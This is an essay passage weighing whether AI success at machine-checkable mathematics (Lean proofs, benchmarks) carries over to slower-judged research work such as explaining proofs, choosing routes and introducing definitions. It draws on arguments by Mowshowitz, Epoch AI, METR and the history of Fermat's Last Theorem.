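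The boldest version of the argument relies on AI speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses METR's assessment to argue that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. On this view, it matters little whether today's models have good judgment, because they will help build models that do. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. His argument also assumes that progress on well-specified tasks will produce progress on less well-specified ones, which is the point in dispute.

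Skeptics reply that the evidence comes mostly from tasks where AI was bound to do well. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because their designers need to judge success mechanically, so the benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks themselves, as a school might teach students to pass the SAT.

Epoch AI is cautious about its own evidence for the same reason. In its *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress mostly covered programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately worked on both, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, and suggested that developers had not focused their training on that setup. But it had only about a year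 of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

If Epoch AI's explanation of WeirdML is right, a quick check is not enough for fast progress, because developers also have to train models for the task. Mathematics had both the check and the training, which weakens the inference from proofs to other research. But a poor result elsewhere may then reflect too little training rather than a limit on what models can do. As developers turn to automating their own research, they have a strong reason to train models for it.

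If mathematical success reflects general ability, models should improve on hard-to-score work some time after they improve on proofs. If it mainly reflects quick checks, the gap between the two should persist or grow. The 2026 experiments favor a delay over a fixed limit, since models did improve on both METR's and Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks, but they give little indication of how long the delay is. One year of rough ratings and two rounds of grading are too little to establish a trend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tasks, said that researchers need to do much more work before they understand what models can do here.

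### The parts of mathematics without a quick check

Mathematicians also do a good deal of work that Lean cannot check, such as writing papers. In the October results, OpenAI's model both proved the Unique Games Conjecture and wrote the paper about it. The proof came with a formal version in Lean, but Moshkovitz found the paper hard to follow. The model did far better on the part that Lean could check, though that may be because OpenAI put less effort into teaching it to write for specialists.

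The table lists some parts of a research program and the judgment each has to wait for. The examples come from the history of Fermat's Last Theorem where possible.

| Part of the work | What shows whether it was good | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| proving a lemma that someone has stated | a proof checker | seconds or minutes |
| writing a formal statement | experts compare it with the intended meaning | minutes for Fermat's Last Theorem, longer with new definitions |
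| explaining a proof | specialists can use the explanation | weeks or months |
| choosing a route | the route leads to a proof | seven years for Wiles, and another for the repair |
| suggesting a connection | other people prove something with it | two years from Frey's suggestion to Ribet's theorem, ten to the finished proof |
| introducing a definition | other people adopt it | five years, by Litt's test |

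A quick check can sometimes rule out bad work in the lower rows without identifying good work. A computer can test a conjecture on millions of cases and may find a counterexample within seconds. If it finds none, the conjecture may still be dull. A program could produce true statements about whole numbers forever, but mathematicians would have no reason to read most of them.

Some intermediate signals also help in choosing a route, although the number of unproved statements is a poor measure of progress on an open problem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had partial results, such as blowup under a non-smooth force, and an AI system could use similar milestones. People would first have to recognize which partial results bring the goal nearer, and Gowers found that judgment missing in his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro.

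Length may be the closest thing to a quick check for definitions. A good definition lets people state and prove other results more briefly, so a developer could reward a model for definitions that shorten many existing proofs in Lean's library. A computer could do the counting, without a five-year wait. But short code is not always clear, which is why Anthropic made both a compact and a readable edition of the Riemann proof. A model trained only to save lines would tend to produce the compact kind.
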